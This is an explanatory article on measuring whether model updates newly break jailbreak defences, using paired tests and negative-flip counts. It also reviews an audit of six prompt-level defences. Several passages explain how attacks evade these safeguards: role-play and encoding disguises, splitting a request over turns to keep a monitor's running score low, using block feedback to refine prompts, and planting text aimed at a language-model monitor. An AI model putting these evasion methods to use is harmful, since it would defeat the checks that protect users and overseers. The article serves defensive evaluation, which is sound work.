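After choosing the attacks, requests and judge, a developer can run every attempt on both the old and new systems and compare the two verdicts on each. An attempt is one harmful request in one disguise, sent with the same settings each time. Its two verdicts place it in one of four cells.

| | Fails against the new system | Succeeds against the new system |
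|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against the old system | Fixed | Still broken |
| Fails against the old system | Still held | Newly broken |

The suite has to include attempts that fail against the old system, because only those can be newly broken. The developer then fills in the cells for each attack class and for the whole suite. In this invented example, a suite has 200 attempts in three classes.

| Class | Attempts | Old successes | New successes | Fixed | Newly broken | Still broken | Still held |
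|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 80 | 36 | 8 | 28 | 0 | 8 | 44 |
| Encoding | 60 | 9 | 19 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 40 |
| Multi-turn | 60 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 44 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 42 | 30 | 12 | 30 | 128 |

The attack success rate falls from 30% to 21%, but 28 of the 30 fixed cases are role-play attacks. Encoding attacks, which hide the request in a cipher or another format, succeed about twice as often as before, and the success rate of attacks spread over several turns is unchanged.

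### Negative flips

Software engineers say that a program has regressed when an update breaks something that used to work. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, applied the idea to image classifiers at Amazon. They used the term "negative flip" for an image that the old model labels correctly and the new one labels wrongly, and measured how common these are:

negative flip rate = images right under the old model and wrong under the new one ÷ all images

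One test compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points. Both copies labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but on 10.4% of the images only one copy was right. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore break about 5.2% of the images and fix as many. Even an update from AlexNet, an early network, to the much more accurate ResNet-152 broke about 3%. A developer could reduce the share of newly broken images to zero by keeping the old model, so that figure means little without the number of fixes.

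Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect under attack in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They took seven image classifiers built to withstand adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong label. For every pair of models, they searched for an alteration to each of 2,000 images that would fool the old model, then for one that would fool the new model. Even when the new model was more robust on average, between 2% and 6% of the images became vulnerable. In one such update, the share of images on which an attack could fool the model fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%, because 6.3% of images became vulnerable while about 7.2% became safe.

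The same experiments show that preventing one kind of regression can cause another. When Angioni and colleagues applied the Amazon team's training method to that update, ordinary negative flips fell from 3.34% to 1.20%, but the share of newly vulnerable images rose from 6.3% to 26.1%. The method rewarded the new model for agreeing with the old one on unaltered images and did nothing to preserve its resistance to attack. Their own method trains on attacked images and penalises the loss of old defences, but it only reduced the share from 6.3% to 6.0%.

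Later, in *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found negative flips in several language model updates, including the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They reduced the flips by up to 40% with a small add-on trained partly to imitate the old model. *FlipGuard* (2024) deals with flips caused by preference alignment, which trains a model on judgements about which answers are better. Refusal training often uses this method, so it could plausibly cause flips too.

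Developers have to rerun the whole suite until they can better predict which attempts will flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to open models and found that no single warning sign worked for all tasks and updates. The questions that flipped were not simply the ones that had been hardest for the old model.

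Yan and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by the total number of cases, while Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of cases that the old model got right. In the example above, the 12 newly broken attempts are 6% of all attempts but 8.6% of the 140 that the old system stopped. For encoding alone, the figures are 18% and 22%.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) gives an existing model the option of declining to answer, and uses the negative flip rate to limit how many previously correct answers the model may lose as a result. A developer could set a similar limit on newly broken attempts before testing a new defence.

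Published comparisons of jailbreaks across model versions mostly give success rates. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found an exception. In the two attack families used on all three of the study's models, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1, but on child safety the rates were almost equal, at 5.15% and 5.02%. The strongest attack also differed between models, so a developer that retested only the old model's worst weakness could easily miss the new model's worst weakness.

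### Testing whether the change is more than luck

Attempts with the same verdict on both systems give no information about which system is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, therefore uses only the attempts whose verdict changed. If the two systems are equally robust, each of these is as likely to be a fix as a new break, like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how far the results are from an even split:

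χ² = (fixed − newly broken)² ÷ (fixed + newly broken)

For the whole suite, this is (30 − 12)² ÷ 42, or 7.71. Luck alone would produce a value at least that large about 0.5% of the time, so the overall improvement is probably real. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same formula to compare how well models write code under different instructions. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which lowers the value here to 6.88 but doesn't change the conclusion.

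A tester who compared 42 successes in 200 with 60 in 200 as if they came from different attempts would get weaker evidence, with a probability of about 4%. Pairing helps because some attempts are easy against both systems and others are hard against both, and comparing each attempt with itself removes that variation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. For the typical pair, a paired test needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

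The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when few verdicts change. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about medical scanners, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) both switch to an exact version below 25 changed verdicts. In the encoding class, only 12 verdicts changed, 11 of them for the worse. The exact test asks how often 12 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least as lopsided as 11 to 1:

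p = 2 × (1 + 12) ÷ 2¹² ≈ 0.006

The 1 is the number of ways to get no heads, the 12 is the number of ways to get exactly one, and the 2 accounts for a split in the opposite direction. Results on these encoding attempts have almost certainly got worse, even though results on the suite as a whole have improved.

The multi-turn class, with one fix and one new break, gives no evidence of a change but doesn't rule one out. Suppose the new system really fixes 5% of such attempts and breaks another 10%. By the standard formula that Kotawala uses, a tester would need about 460 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and this class has 60. A report that lists the class as "unchanged" should also give the smallest change the test could have detected.

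### False flips

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attempt can fail on one run and succeed on the next even if nobody has touched the system. If it succeeds with probability *p* each time, then the chance that two runs make it look newly broken is:

chance of a false new break = (1 − *p*) × *p*

The chance of a false fix is the same. With *p* at 50%, 25% of reruns look newly broken and 25% look fixed. With *p* at 10%, each figure is 9%.

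If all 60 attempts in the encoding class had a 15% chance of success against both systems, the developer should expect between seven and eight false new breaks and as many false fixes. Eleven new breaks would not be very surprising on their own, but there was only one fix, which is the evidence that encoding got worse. McNemar's test allows for this noise because noise moves attempts in both directions equally often. But the test doesn't show which of the 11 breaks are real, and an engineer who investigates each one may waste time on several that are not.

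The balance disappears if the developer takes the old system's verdicts from its records instead of rerunning it. People usually save a jailbreak because it worked. One that works half the time will fail on half of its reruns, and each failure will look like a fix. A file of failed attempts has the opposite bias, because each attempt can only stay the same or look newly broken. The developer should choose the suite first and then run both systems on it.

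*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how common this variation is. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to four open models of moderate size. Each model received each request twenty times, with different random seeds and at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are). The verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely word, it changed for 5% to 12%. Some of these changes came from the judge, and others probably came from rounding differences in the hardware.

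A judge's mistakes alone can produce many false flips. Wei, Shang and Bai (2026), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, checked their main judge, GPT-4o mini, against 2,000 human labels and found that it recognised about 86% of real jailbreaks. If an attempt succeeded against both systems and the judge's mistakes on the two answers were independent, the judge would miss the old success and catch the new one about 12% of the time, making an old weakness look new.

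Small differences in how the tester runs a model also affect the results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on the same Llama model under several reasonable set-ups. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the formatting around the prompt and the model's numerical precision. If the old and new systems ran with different set-ups, some of the flips would come from that difference.

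### Repeated runs and control tests

By running each attempt several times on both systems, the developer can compare success rates instead of single yes-or-no verdicts and look for large changes, such as a rise from one success in ten to nine in ten. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this with 2,000 exam questions and two pairs of models, asking each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but 11.0% of the questions had become reliably easier and 10.3% reliably harder. Scores fell in physics and rose in law, economics and psychology.

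Cacioli also checked what a single run at temperature zero would have shown for the same update. It flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those had not changed reliably over ten runs. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably. A single run may similarly miss jailbreak attempts that go from succeeding rarely to succeeding often. Rerunning only the flagged attempts would remove many false alarms but would not find the missed ones.

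The number of runs needed depends on the purpose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where questions of every difficulty are equally common. Asking each question twice removes a third of the variance in the average score, and asking it four times removes half. No number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For estimating a success rate across a class, new attempts therefore soon become more useful than further repeats, but identifying individual newly broken attempts takes more repeats. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it can change the behaviour under test. The developer should test at the temperature its customers use, even if that takes more runs.

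As a control, the developer should also run the suite twice on the old system, sort the results into the same four cells and count the apparent new breaks. If comparing the old system with the new one gives no more apparent new breaks than the control did, there is little reason to think the update caused any. The control includes random variation in both the answers and the judge, so the developer doesn't have to estimate either separately.

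This control does not cover the effects of training a new model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 small models, three for each of 25 collections of text. The three models for each collection differed only in the random seed of their initial training. The team repeated the safety training with a second seed to get 150 models, then sent each one 3,212 jailbreak prompts twenty times.

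Two models that shared their initial training had nearly the same weaknesses. Each prompt's success rate on one model correlated at 0.984 with its success rate on the other. For models trained separately on the same text, the correlation was 0.811, hardly higher than for models trained on different text (0.779). The most effective of the 91 jailbreak templates against a given model was also the most effective against one that shared its initial training 67% of the time, but only 27% of the time against a separately trained model.

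An update that includes a newly trained base model will therefore probably have some newly broken attempts, whatever its defences are. To find out whether the new defence caused them, the developer has to test that defence on the old base model too. The models in this study had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Nobody has repeated the experiment on models that large because each training run costs so much.

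A developer that tests many classes will also find some apparent changes by luck. If 20 classes have not changed and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each *p* value by the number of classes tested. MRI-Eval multiplies by nine when it compares two models in nine subject areas. In the invented example, correcting for three classes raises the *p* value for encoding from 0.006 to 0.019, which is still below the usual limit of 0.05. With eight or more classes, it would exceed that limit. The developer could then write new encoding attempts and test that class alone, which needs no correction because it is a single test.

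### When a class counts as solved

Role-play attacks fell from 36 successes to 8 in the example. Eight successes in 80 attempts is a measured rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, so the class is much improved but not solved. To call a class solved, a developer has to name a threshold and an amount of attacker effort, then show that the upper confidence limit on the success rate is below the threshold. None of the three classes would pass at any threshold a developer is likely to choose.

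Even a class with no successes needs a limit. If the true success rate is *p*, then the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

No successes in 60 tries therefore rules out rates above about 5%, and no successes in 300 rules out rates above about 1%. A developer that wants to claim a rate below one in a thousand needs about 3,000 tries with no successes. When some tries succeed, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning. Beyer and colleagues use it to show how imprecise the estimate from a typical suite is. With 75 successes in 150 prompts, the true rate could be from 41.7% to 58.3%.

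The upper limit rises if the judge misses jailbreaks. FAR.AI's judge recognised about 76% of them, so no recorded successes in *n* tries would give a limit of about 3.9 ÷ *n* instead of 3 ÷ *n*. The limit also rises with the number of classes, because a developer that wants to be 95% sure of 20 claims at once needs more than 95% confidence in each. That raises the limit for each class from 3 ÷ *n* to roughly 6 ÷ *n*.

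The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but jailbreak attempts seldom are. Testers usually write a template, a fixed disguise with a gap for the harmful request, and fill it with many requests. If the new system has learned to recognise the template, all of those attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts by putting 30 requests into each of ten templates, and none succeeds. The right upper limit is somewhere between 1%, which would apply if every attempt were independent, and 26%, which would apply if the template alone decided the outcome and the tester had only ten independent results.

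Miller describes how to adjust the margin of error when a test has several questions about the same passage of text. On one reading test, the adjustment made the margin about three times as wide, as if the test had only a ninth as many questions. His formula uses the variation in scores to estimate how strongly related questions agree. When every attempt has failed, the scores don't vary, so the tester has to estimate the agreement from earlier results and should report the number of templates next to the number of attempts.

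Related attempts affect the test for newly broken cases in the same way. If all 11 new breaks in the encoding class used the same cipher, they would be good evidence that this cipher now works better on many requests, but weak evidence about other encodings. When Kotawala grouped the questions in one benchmark by subject, the number of neighbouring pairs on its leaderboard that could not be reliably separated rose from four of nine to six.

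### Weighting the classes

The overall success rate weights each class by its share of the suite, which in the invented example is 40% for role-play and 30% for each of the others. A developer that chooses its own weights, adding up to 1, can calculate:

weighted change = sum over classes of (weight × change in success rate)

The success rate fell by 35 points for role-play attacks and rose by about 17 points for encoding attacks. The new system is therefore worse overall if encoding attacks count more than 2.1 times as much as role-play attacks.

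A developer could weight each class by how often attackers use it, estimated from its logs. But the logs record attacks on the old system, and once role-play stops working, many attackers will switch to something else and the weights will be out of date. A determined attacker will look for the class that works best, which was role-play against the old system, at 45%, and is encoding against the new one, at 32%. By that measure the new system is safer, although it is easier to break for an attacker who can only use encoding. The developer should calculate both figures, because users who copy a prompt from a forum behave differently from people who test every method they can find.

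Severity is another possible weight, and it depends partly on how useful the answers are. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken model tended to be about as accurate as an ordinary model one or two levels of capability below it, though this varied widely between jailbreaks. If encoded requests got answers half as useful as those from role-play, the developer could reasonably halve the weight of encoding. But it would have to measure usefulness on the new model, since more capable models are better at reading ciphers.

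The four cells also don't show changes in severity. An attempt counts as "still broken" even if the old system gave a vague answer and the new one gives working instructions. Echterhoff and colleagues had a similar problem with summaries, which can get better or worse without being simply right or wrong, so they scored each summary under both models and recorded the difference. A jailbreak tester could do the same with the judge's scores for how specific and complete an answer is.

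Good results elsewhere cannot make up for a serious failure, however they are weighted, so the developer should keep a separate limit for the most dangerous subjects and use weights only for the rest.

### How finely to divide the classes

The number of solved classes also depends on how the developer divides attacks into classes. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues sorts attacks into both broad categories and narrower mechanisms, and a defence could have quite different totals at the two levels. Suppose a class has no successes in 300 independent attempts, which meets a threshold of 1%. If the developer splits it into ten classes of 30 attempts each, the upper limit for each class is about 10%, and the count falls from one solved class to none. If the developer instead counted every class without a success as solved, the same split would raise the count from one to ten.

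Merging classes can hide a new weakness. If the developer in the example combined role-play and encoding into one class, "single-message attacks", that class would have 29 fixes and 11 new breaks. Successes would fall from 45 to 27 out of 140, and the improvement would be statistically significant by McNemar's test, but the results would not show that successful encoding attacks had doubled. The developer therefore has to choose the classes before seeing any results, use the same ones for both versions, and publish the four counts for each class.

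## How a defence can make other attacks easier

Counting newly broken cases can show that an attack has become easier, but not why. The reason depends on what the defence does to a prompt and which attacks its designers had in mind. Pratap and colleagues investigated this in an audit of six defences. For each one, they wrote down the assumption about attacks that it relies on, predicted what would happen if an attack violated that assumption, and only then inspected the data. They found that the defences gave little protection against attacks their designers had not planned for. They also argued that some defences made models less safe, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

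### What the six defences assume

All six defences work on the prompt or the conversation without changing the model, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can add them. Their designers mostly tested them on automatically generated attacks such as GCG, which uses the model's internal calculations to search for a suffix of odd characters. Pratap and colleagues instead used what they call semantic attacks. These are fluent prompts, such as role-play or an invented emergency, whose harmful meaning is spread through the whole text, so removing any single part does not make them harmless.

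SmoothLLM relies on suffixes being fragile. Its designers call a suffix *k*-unstable if changing at least *k* of its characters makes the jailbreak fail. The defence takes a majority vote over the answers to *N* randomly altered copies of the prompt. If each copy independently has a chance α of producing a safe answer, then:

chance that the vote is safe = Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 to *N*

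The audit used ten copies. If each has a 70% chance of being safe, the vote is safe 95% of the time, but at 30% the vote is safe only 15% of the time, which is worse than a single copy. The original paper, *SmoothLLM* (2023), reported that the defence cut GCG's success rate to below 1%. But misspelling a few words does not change the plot of a role-play story, so the defence should do little against one. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the theory by letting an attack survive *k* changes with some small probability, but the guarantee still means little unless small changes usually break the attack.

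Erase-and-Check deletes more and more text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the defence blocks the prompt. When an attacker adds a suffix to a plainly harmful request, and the suffix is no longer than the maximum deletion, one of the shortened versions contains only the request. The defence therefore detects such prompts at least as often as its filter detects plain harmful requests. This guarantee doesn't cover prompts whose harmful meaning is spread throughout the text.

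Two other defences rewrite the prompt. Semantic Smoothing makes several paraphrases, summaries or similar versions and takes a vote on the model's answers. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides a random share of the words (30% in the audit), asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote on the answers to several reconstructions. Both assume that rewriting destroys the attack and keeps the prompt's meaning. But a semantic attack works through the prompt's meaning, so a faithful rewrite preserves the attack.

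A perplexity filter works only against attacks that are improbable text. Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed the version in the audit, found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. They acknowledged that their method fails on attack prompts written by people.

The sequential monitor scores each turn of a conversation. A score is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than part of an ordinary conversation, and negative if it looks less like one. The monitor keeps a running total that never drops below zero:

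new total = max(0, old total + score for this turn)

A defence that uses the CUSUM rule keeps a running total of the scores in a conversation and stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. Statisticians have proved that CUSUM detects a change about as quickly as any rule with the same number of false alarms can, but this holds only if the scores tend to be positive once an attack starts. An attacker can keep the scores close to zero by splitting a request into innocent-looking questions.

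### What the audit found

The team ran six open models, with between 14 and 35 billion parameters, on a local workstation. The 100 single-message prompts were all static attacks, drawn from the team's own work and more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and academic papers. The audit's 13,800 records are not all separate tests of a defence. They include 3,000 perplexity results at five thresholds, 1,800 results from running Erase-and-Check at three deletion depths, and 6,000 conversations with the monitor. The undefended comparison consists of 600 records, one answer from each model to each prompt.

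| Defence | Prediction if the attack violates the assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Attack success at or above the undefended rate | Average of 15.2%, against 13.3% undefended |
| Erase-and-Check | The same success rate however much text it deletes | 13.2% after deleting 10%, 30% or 50% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | The model rebuilds the attack, and voting adds noise | Average of 10.7%, with large changes in both directions |
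| Semantic Smoothing | Attack success at or above the undefended rate | Average of 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Almost no detections at any threshold | No detections in 3,000 records |
| Sequential monitor | Few alarms, and no more during attacks than at other times | Alarms in 12.1% of successful attacks and 15.1% of other conversations |

Most of the predictions held up, but some were easier to satisfy than others. The prediction that the perplexity filter would detect no attacks was specific enough to be clearly wrong, while "the model rebuilds the attack, and voting adds noise" would fit almost any result. IBM's Granite, for example, resisted the attacks much better, and it is hard to see why it would if it had rebuilt them faithfully.

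The next table gives the attack success rate for each single-message test. Bold marks the 11 of 30 results that are above the same model's undefended rate.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | **4%** | 0% | 0% | **5%** |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | **4%** | **11%** | 0% | **1.5%** | **1.2%** |
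| Phi-4 | 24% | **38%** | 20% | **36%** | **32%** | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | **62.5%** | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | **1%** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence. Four models refused every prompt without a defence, and no defence made Phi-4 or Granite as safe as those four. But a good result on single messages was a poor guide to how a model handled conversations. When the team split requests over four turns with the monitor running, attacks on DeepSeek succeeded 75.7% of the time, and only OLMo kept the rate as low as 5%.

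Other studies have also found that defences against strange suffixes do little against fluent prompts. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a perplexity filter helped only against GCG. But the same benchmark shows that a defence can work outside the conditions of its guarantee. A well-known hand-written prompt, which asks the model to play an amoral character, succeeded 90% of the time against the open model Vicuna with no defence, 73% with SmoothLLM and 1% with Erase-and-Check. The prompt has no suffix for Erase-and-Check to delete, so the safety filter probably recognised the prompt itself as harmful. Auditing a defence's assumptions can therefore identify where its guarantee lapses, but someone still has to measure how well the defence works there.

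### Why the eleven increases are weak evidence of harm

Counting only the increases makes the defences look more harmful than they were. In 20 of the 30 results, the model started with an attack success rate of 0%, so random variation could only push the rate up. Seven of the 11 increases came from these results. The other ten results could have moved either way, and in those the rate fell six times and rose four times.

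Phi-4's rise under SmoothLLM, from 24 successful attacks to 38, is the largest. Pratap and colleagues did not correct its *p* value of about 0.03 for the 30 comparisons they made, and a Bonferroni correction would raise it to nearly 1. Their test also treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different prompts, although the prompts were the same. A paired test could give a *p* value anywhere from about 0.0001 to about 0.1, depending on how many of the original 24 successes are among the later 38. The team has released its records, so this overlap is easy to check.

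Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing is twice as big as Phi-4's rise, which the paper calls the largest single-message effect in the study. With a *p* value below 0.001, Granite's fall would also remain significant after correction. The most convincing change for either of the two vulnerable models is therefore an improvement. However, 43 of the 600 runs with this defence ended in errors, which may not have been spread evenly over the models.

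Ordinary variation is enough to explain why Gemma's attack success rate rose from 0% to 5% behind the perplexity filter. The filter can only block prompts, and its detector never fired. After no successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate a second run would produce five or more successes about 18% of the time. Reruns of the same prompts do vary this much. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts changed when researchers repeated a test with the model always choosing its most likely word. At a temperature of 1, Larsen saw at least one change over five runs for 12% to 24% of requests.

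The rise in the attack success rate on DeepSeek from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check is harder to explain. If it represents 11 prompts out of 100, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is about 0.0007, or 0.02 after correcting for 30 comparisons. That is the lowest probability for any of the 11 increases. Yet Erase-and-Check, as the paper describes it, can also only block prompts, so it should not be able to raise the success rate.

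The program may have worked differently from the paper's description. The paper lists 283 records in which every shortened version of the prompt was unsafe, and counts 91 of them as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Under the published rule, one unsafe version is enough to block a prompt, so the defence should have stopped all 91. Either the program did not follow this rule or the labels mean something else. Until someone resolves this, DeepSeek's rise is weak evidence about Erase-and-Check. DeepSeek's rise also makes Phi-4's less convincing, because it shows that the success rate in this study could move by 11 points for unknown reasons. The success rate on Phi-4 also dropped from 24% to 11% behind the perplexity filter, whose detector never fired. A separate rule based on token counts filtered 803 of the 3,000 records and may be responsible, but the paper does not explain the drop.

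Errors by the judge could also have contributed to the result. The team used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and had three people check some of its labels, but the paper gives no error rates. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) decided against using a guard classifier as a judge because it can react to harmful words even when the model has given no harmful help. On requests disguised as computer code, the classifier's verdicts differed by up to 40 points from those of a judge with a detailed marking scheme, and neither was consistently higher. Most prompts in the audit are unlike these, but SmoothLLM fills prompts with typing errors, and if those change how often the judge is wrong, they would also change the measured success rate.

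The paper's table puts the average attack success rate with the monitor 28.8 points above the undefended rate, but the monitor faced attacks spread over four turns while the undefended models faced single messages. The paper warns that the absolute values are not comparable, and the same warning applies to the difference. The team never ran the multi-turn attacks without the monitor, so its effect is unknown. It probably did no harm, since it can only stop conversations, but it also did very little good. Attacks succeeded in 2,526 of 6,000 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those. Even if every alarm had come in time, the success rate would have fallen only from 42.1% to 37.0%. The monitor's designers had reported stopping 93% of attacks on their own benchmark, where the individual steps looked more suspicious. Half of the audit's conversations used a keyword scorer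 and half used a language model. The paper combines the results, so one scorer may have done much better than the other.

Two other studies that tested some of the same defences found no such increases. *JailbreakBench* tested 48 combinations of four attacks, four models and three defences (SmoothLLM, a perplexity filter and Erase-and-Check). No attack succeeded more often with a defence than without one, and the 12 combinations that started at 0% stayed there. However, the benchmark reused prompts that attackers had found or tuned without the defence, so in most combinations the success rate was more likely to fall than rise.

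In the other study, *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), SmoothLLM cut the average attack success rate on the large model Qwen2.5-72B from 23.7% to 0.4%, but the system also refused 96% of harmless prompts. SmoothLLM's effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, the settings and the implementation. The same study also tested a defence that shows the model examples of refusals before each prompt. One attack's success rate rose from 45.1% to 48.8% with this defence, but the difference is three prompts out of 82, far too few to count as a new weakness.

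### Noise and majority votes

After seeing the Phi-4 result, Pratap and colleagues conjectured in their audit that random character changes leave the role-play story intact but disturb the surface of the text, on which the model's refusal training depends. This would make a model comply if it was already close to doing so, but not if it refuses firmly. If they are right, more noise should increase attack success further on borderline models. They could not test this because they ran SmoothLLM with only one amount of noise.

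An older experiment gives the idea some support. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) sent 17 models 450 harmful requests disguised only by small random changes. Trying 25 altered copies of each request raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 points on models such as Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2. Editing, inserting or deleting scattered characters usually worked better than adding a block of random text.

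Much of that rise may have come from the number of tries. Each model always chose its most likely next word, so the unaltered request could get only one answer, while the altered copies gave the attacker 25 chances. When Vega and colleagues let the models vary their answers and gave the unaltered requests the same number of tries, adding noise tended to lower the success rate, but deleting characters still raised it for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. So some kinds of noise weaken refusal in some models, but the effect is much less general than it appears from the headline figures. SmoothLLM also takes a majority vote, whereas these attackers needed only some of their copies to work.

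The vote can raise the success rate even without the noise, because it exaggerates whichever outcome is more likely. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 70% of the time on its own will win about 85% of votes among ten copies, while one that succeeds 30% of the time will win only about 5%. The average for a model therefore rises if enough of its successes come from prompts that work more often than not. By the formula above, voting alone could raise an average of 24% to at most about 30%, whatever the mixture of prompts. If Phi-4's rate did reach 38%, something else must have contributed.

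To tell whether the noise or the vote caused the rise, a tester could do two more runs, one sending noisy copies singly without a vote and the other taking a vote over unaltered copies. A rise in only one of these runs would suggest that the part it kept, the noise or the vote, is the cause.

### Rewriting that helps the attacker

Semantic Smoothing raised the attack success rate from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite. Pratap and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing might turn a request the model has learned to refuse into one it has not. This is plausible because earlier researchers jailbroke models by deliberately rewriting harmful requests as persuasive appeals. A defence that improves the wording of a clumsy prompt could have the same effect without any extra effort from the attacker.

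However, the audit does not show that this happened. With 100 undefended and 200 defended attempts per model, differences this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time for Phi-4 and 28% of the time for Granite. Semantic Smoothing also takes a vote, which could account for part of the rise. Testing the idea would require saving the paraphrases, sending them to the model one at a time, and comparing them with the original prompts given the same number of tries. If some paraphrases reliably worked where the originals failed, researchers could then examine what the rewriting had changed.

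Self-Denoised Smoothing has a similar weakness in principle. It hides only 30% of a role-play prompt, so the most natural way to fill the gaps is to restore the role-play. That would explain why the defence fails to help, but not why the attack success rate on Phi-4 rose to 36%. That rise could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.06 before any correction).

### Components that become targets or give information away

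Every filter or monitor that a developer adds is another program that an attacker can try to fool. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that groups similar queries from all users and has a second model judge each group. The defence cut one automated attack's success rate from 77% to 0% and another's from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to the grouping or to the second model succeeded up to 100% of the time.

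This does not mean that the defence made the system easier to break, because a component that can only block prompts will never let through one that the rest of the system would have stopped. The adapted attacks succeeded more often than the original ones had against the simpler system, but Sabolić and colleagues think this is because the added text also helped them get past the first filter. The adapted attacks might therefore have done better than the original ones against the simpler system too, but only running them on that system would show whether they do.

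An added component can let attacks succeed that previously failed if it can do more than block, for example by rewriting the prompt, choosing between several answers, or overruling another safeguard. A developer can also cause this indirectly by relaxing refusal training because a filter is now in place. An attacker who gets past the filter then faces a model that is less likely to refuse than before. The developer can detect the effect of the relaxed training by testing the new model without its filter.

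Language models used as monitors are a special concern because they take the conversation they judge as input, so an attacker can include text aimed at the monitor. Pratap and colleagues raise this possibility for their own monitor but do not report separate results for its language-model scorer, so it remains a conjecture for that monitor.

Filters also leak information. When a system visibly blocks a query, the attacker learns that this version failed and can change it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that had got past Anthropic's classifier, needs only this feedback. Earlier defences for image classifiers had a similar weakness. In 2019 researchers proposed flagging users who sent a series of very similar images, which suggested they were searching for one that would fool the system. Others extended the idea by comparing images across all users. In 2023 an attack called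 OARS broke these defences by first probing the detector to learn how different its images had to be to avoid being flagged.

### Training tied to the surface of an attack

Refusal training can teach a model to recognise the form of known attacks instead of harmful requests. Vega and colleagues saw signs of this in a version of the open model Zephyr that its developers had trained to resist GCG suffixes. The suffixes used in training were always 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). When the team added random suffixes to harmful requests, the model resisted long ones well but lost much of its protection against shorter ones. It also refused more harmless questions as the suffix grew longer, and many of these refusals repeated the sentence from its safety training word for word. The model had apparently learned to refuse when it saw a long string of nonsense, whatever the question.

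The experiment shows that protection can depend on an attack's form. It doesn't show that training created a weakness, because the trained model was still safer overall than the original against random changes. However, if a developer replaced broader refusal training with this training, attacks that used to fail could well succeed, because the model would be less resistant to any attack without a long suffix.

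There is better evidence that training against one risk can increase another. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) examined 32 models that developers had altered to reduce harmful content, social bias or leaks of private data, and measured the risks that each alteration was not meant to affect. The change in risk was statistically significant in 77.1% of 166 comparisons, and most of the significant changes were for the worse. Some increases did not appear when the team asked direct questions, only when it used stronger attacks to extract private data.

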